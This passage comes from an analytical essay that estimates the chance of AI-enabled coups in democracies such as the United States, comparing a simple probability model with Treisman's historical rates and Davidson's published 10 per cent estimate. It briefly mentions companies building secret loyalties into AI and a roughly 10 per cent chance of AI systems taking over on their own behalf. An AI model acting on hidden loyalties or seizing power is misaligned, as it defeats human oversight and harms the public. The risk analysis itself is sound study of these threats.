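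If a is 0.2 and b is 0.002, the old rate contributes more than half of P only if dc is below about 1 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the need for cooperation was the binding constraint would then have to give AI less than a 1.4 per cent chance of removing that need within ten years. Being almost certain that something else has been preventing coups would also put dc below 1 per cent, but that certainty is hard to justify when researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups and have not agreed on a list.

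The historical rate is a much better guide to the next year than to the next decade. No country is close to replacing its whole army with machines, so d could easily be below 1 per cent for a single year.

The old rate also matters more if P covers every way a democracy might decline. Treisman's estimate based on Freedom House ratings implies a risk of about 6 per cent a decade for the United States. If we use that figure for b, P rises to nearly 9 per cent, and the old rate contributes slightly more than half of it. But a country can lose Freedom House's "free" label without anyone seizing power.

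The reason for the low historical rate matters more than its exact value, because it can affect the other inputs as well. Someone who thinks attempts are rare because hardly anyone in a rich democracy wants to seize power should choose a low c. Setting c to 0.2 lowers P to 1.4 per cent, a much bigger reduction than any change to b can produce.

The formula also treats the inputs as independent, although d and a may rise together. Very fast progress could both make AI more likely to replace soldiers and give governments less time to prepare. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with d at 0.5 and a at 0.35 if progress is fast, and d at 0.1 and a at 0.05 if it is slow. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2, but P rises from 4.4 to about 6.5 per cent because the high values occur together.

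Another simplification is that AI either removes the need for cooperation or leaves it unchanged. A plotter might be able to replace soldiers with AI but still need power-station workers and tax officials, in which case the risk would probably lie between a and b.

### Published estimates

Davidson gave AXRP a figure of 10 per cent for the United States in 2025. That is higher than the 4.4 per cent in the example, but he set no time limit. If the risk stayed at 4.4 per cent a decade, the cumulative risk would reach 10 per cent after about 24 years. For it to reach 10 per cent within one decade, a would have to be about 0.47 instead of 0.2.

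He explained his figure by describing a chain of events. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that some of them would use AI to gain more influence. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as building secret loyalties into AI, or that the plan would work. As a rough guide, he gave each of these last two steps a probability of 40 per cent.

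Two such steps give a combined probability of 16 per cent. To bring the total down to 10 per cent, the steps he considered fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63 per cent, which fits his description. But small changes to the probabilities of the two doubtful steps have a large effect. Their combined probability is 4 per cent if each is 20 per cent likely, and 25 per cent if each is 50 per cent likely.

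Davidson noticed that counting seizures by a company and by the executive branch separately would raise the figure. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent. He also put the chance of AI systems taking over on their own behalf at roughly 10 per cent.

Treisman's estimates for the United States cover any breakdown of democracy but do not account for AI. They are about 0.4 per cent a decade on the Polity measure and 0.7 per cent on the V-Dem measure. If Davidson's 10 per cent referred to one decade, it would be 14 to 25 times as high as these estimates. He did not start from a historical rate, so switching between Treisman's two estimates would not change his figure.

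Treisman's figures may also be too precise. Using data for 2018, he estimated the American risk on the Polity measure at 0.04 per cent a year, but Polity stopped classing the United States as a democracy in 2020. Treisman thinks Polity was wrong, because the decision did not fit its criteria or past practice, but he accepts that a very rare event may have happened. Even a small chance that a model is badly wrong can raise the overall risk well above the model's estimate. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the true risk was 2 per cent a year, the overall risk would be 0.14 per cent a year, more than three times Treisman's estimate.
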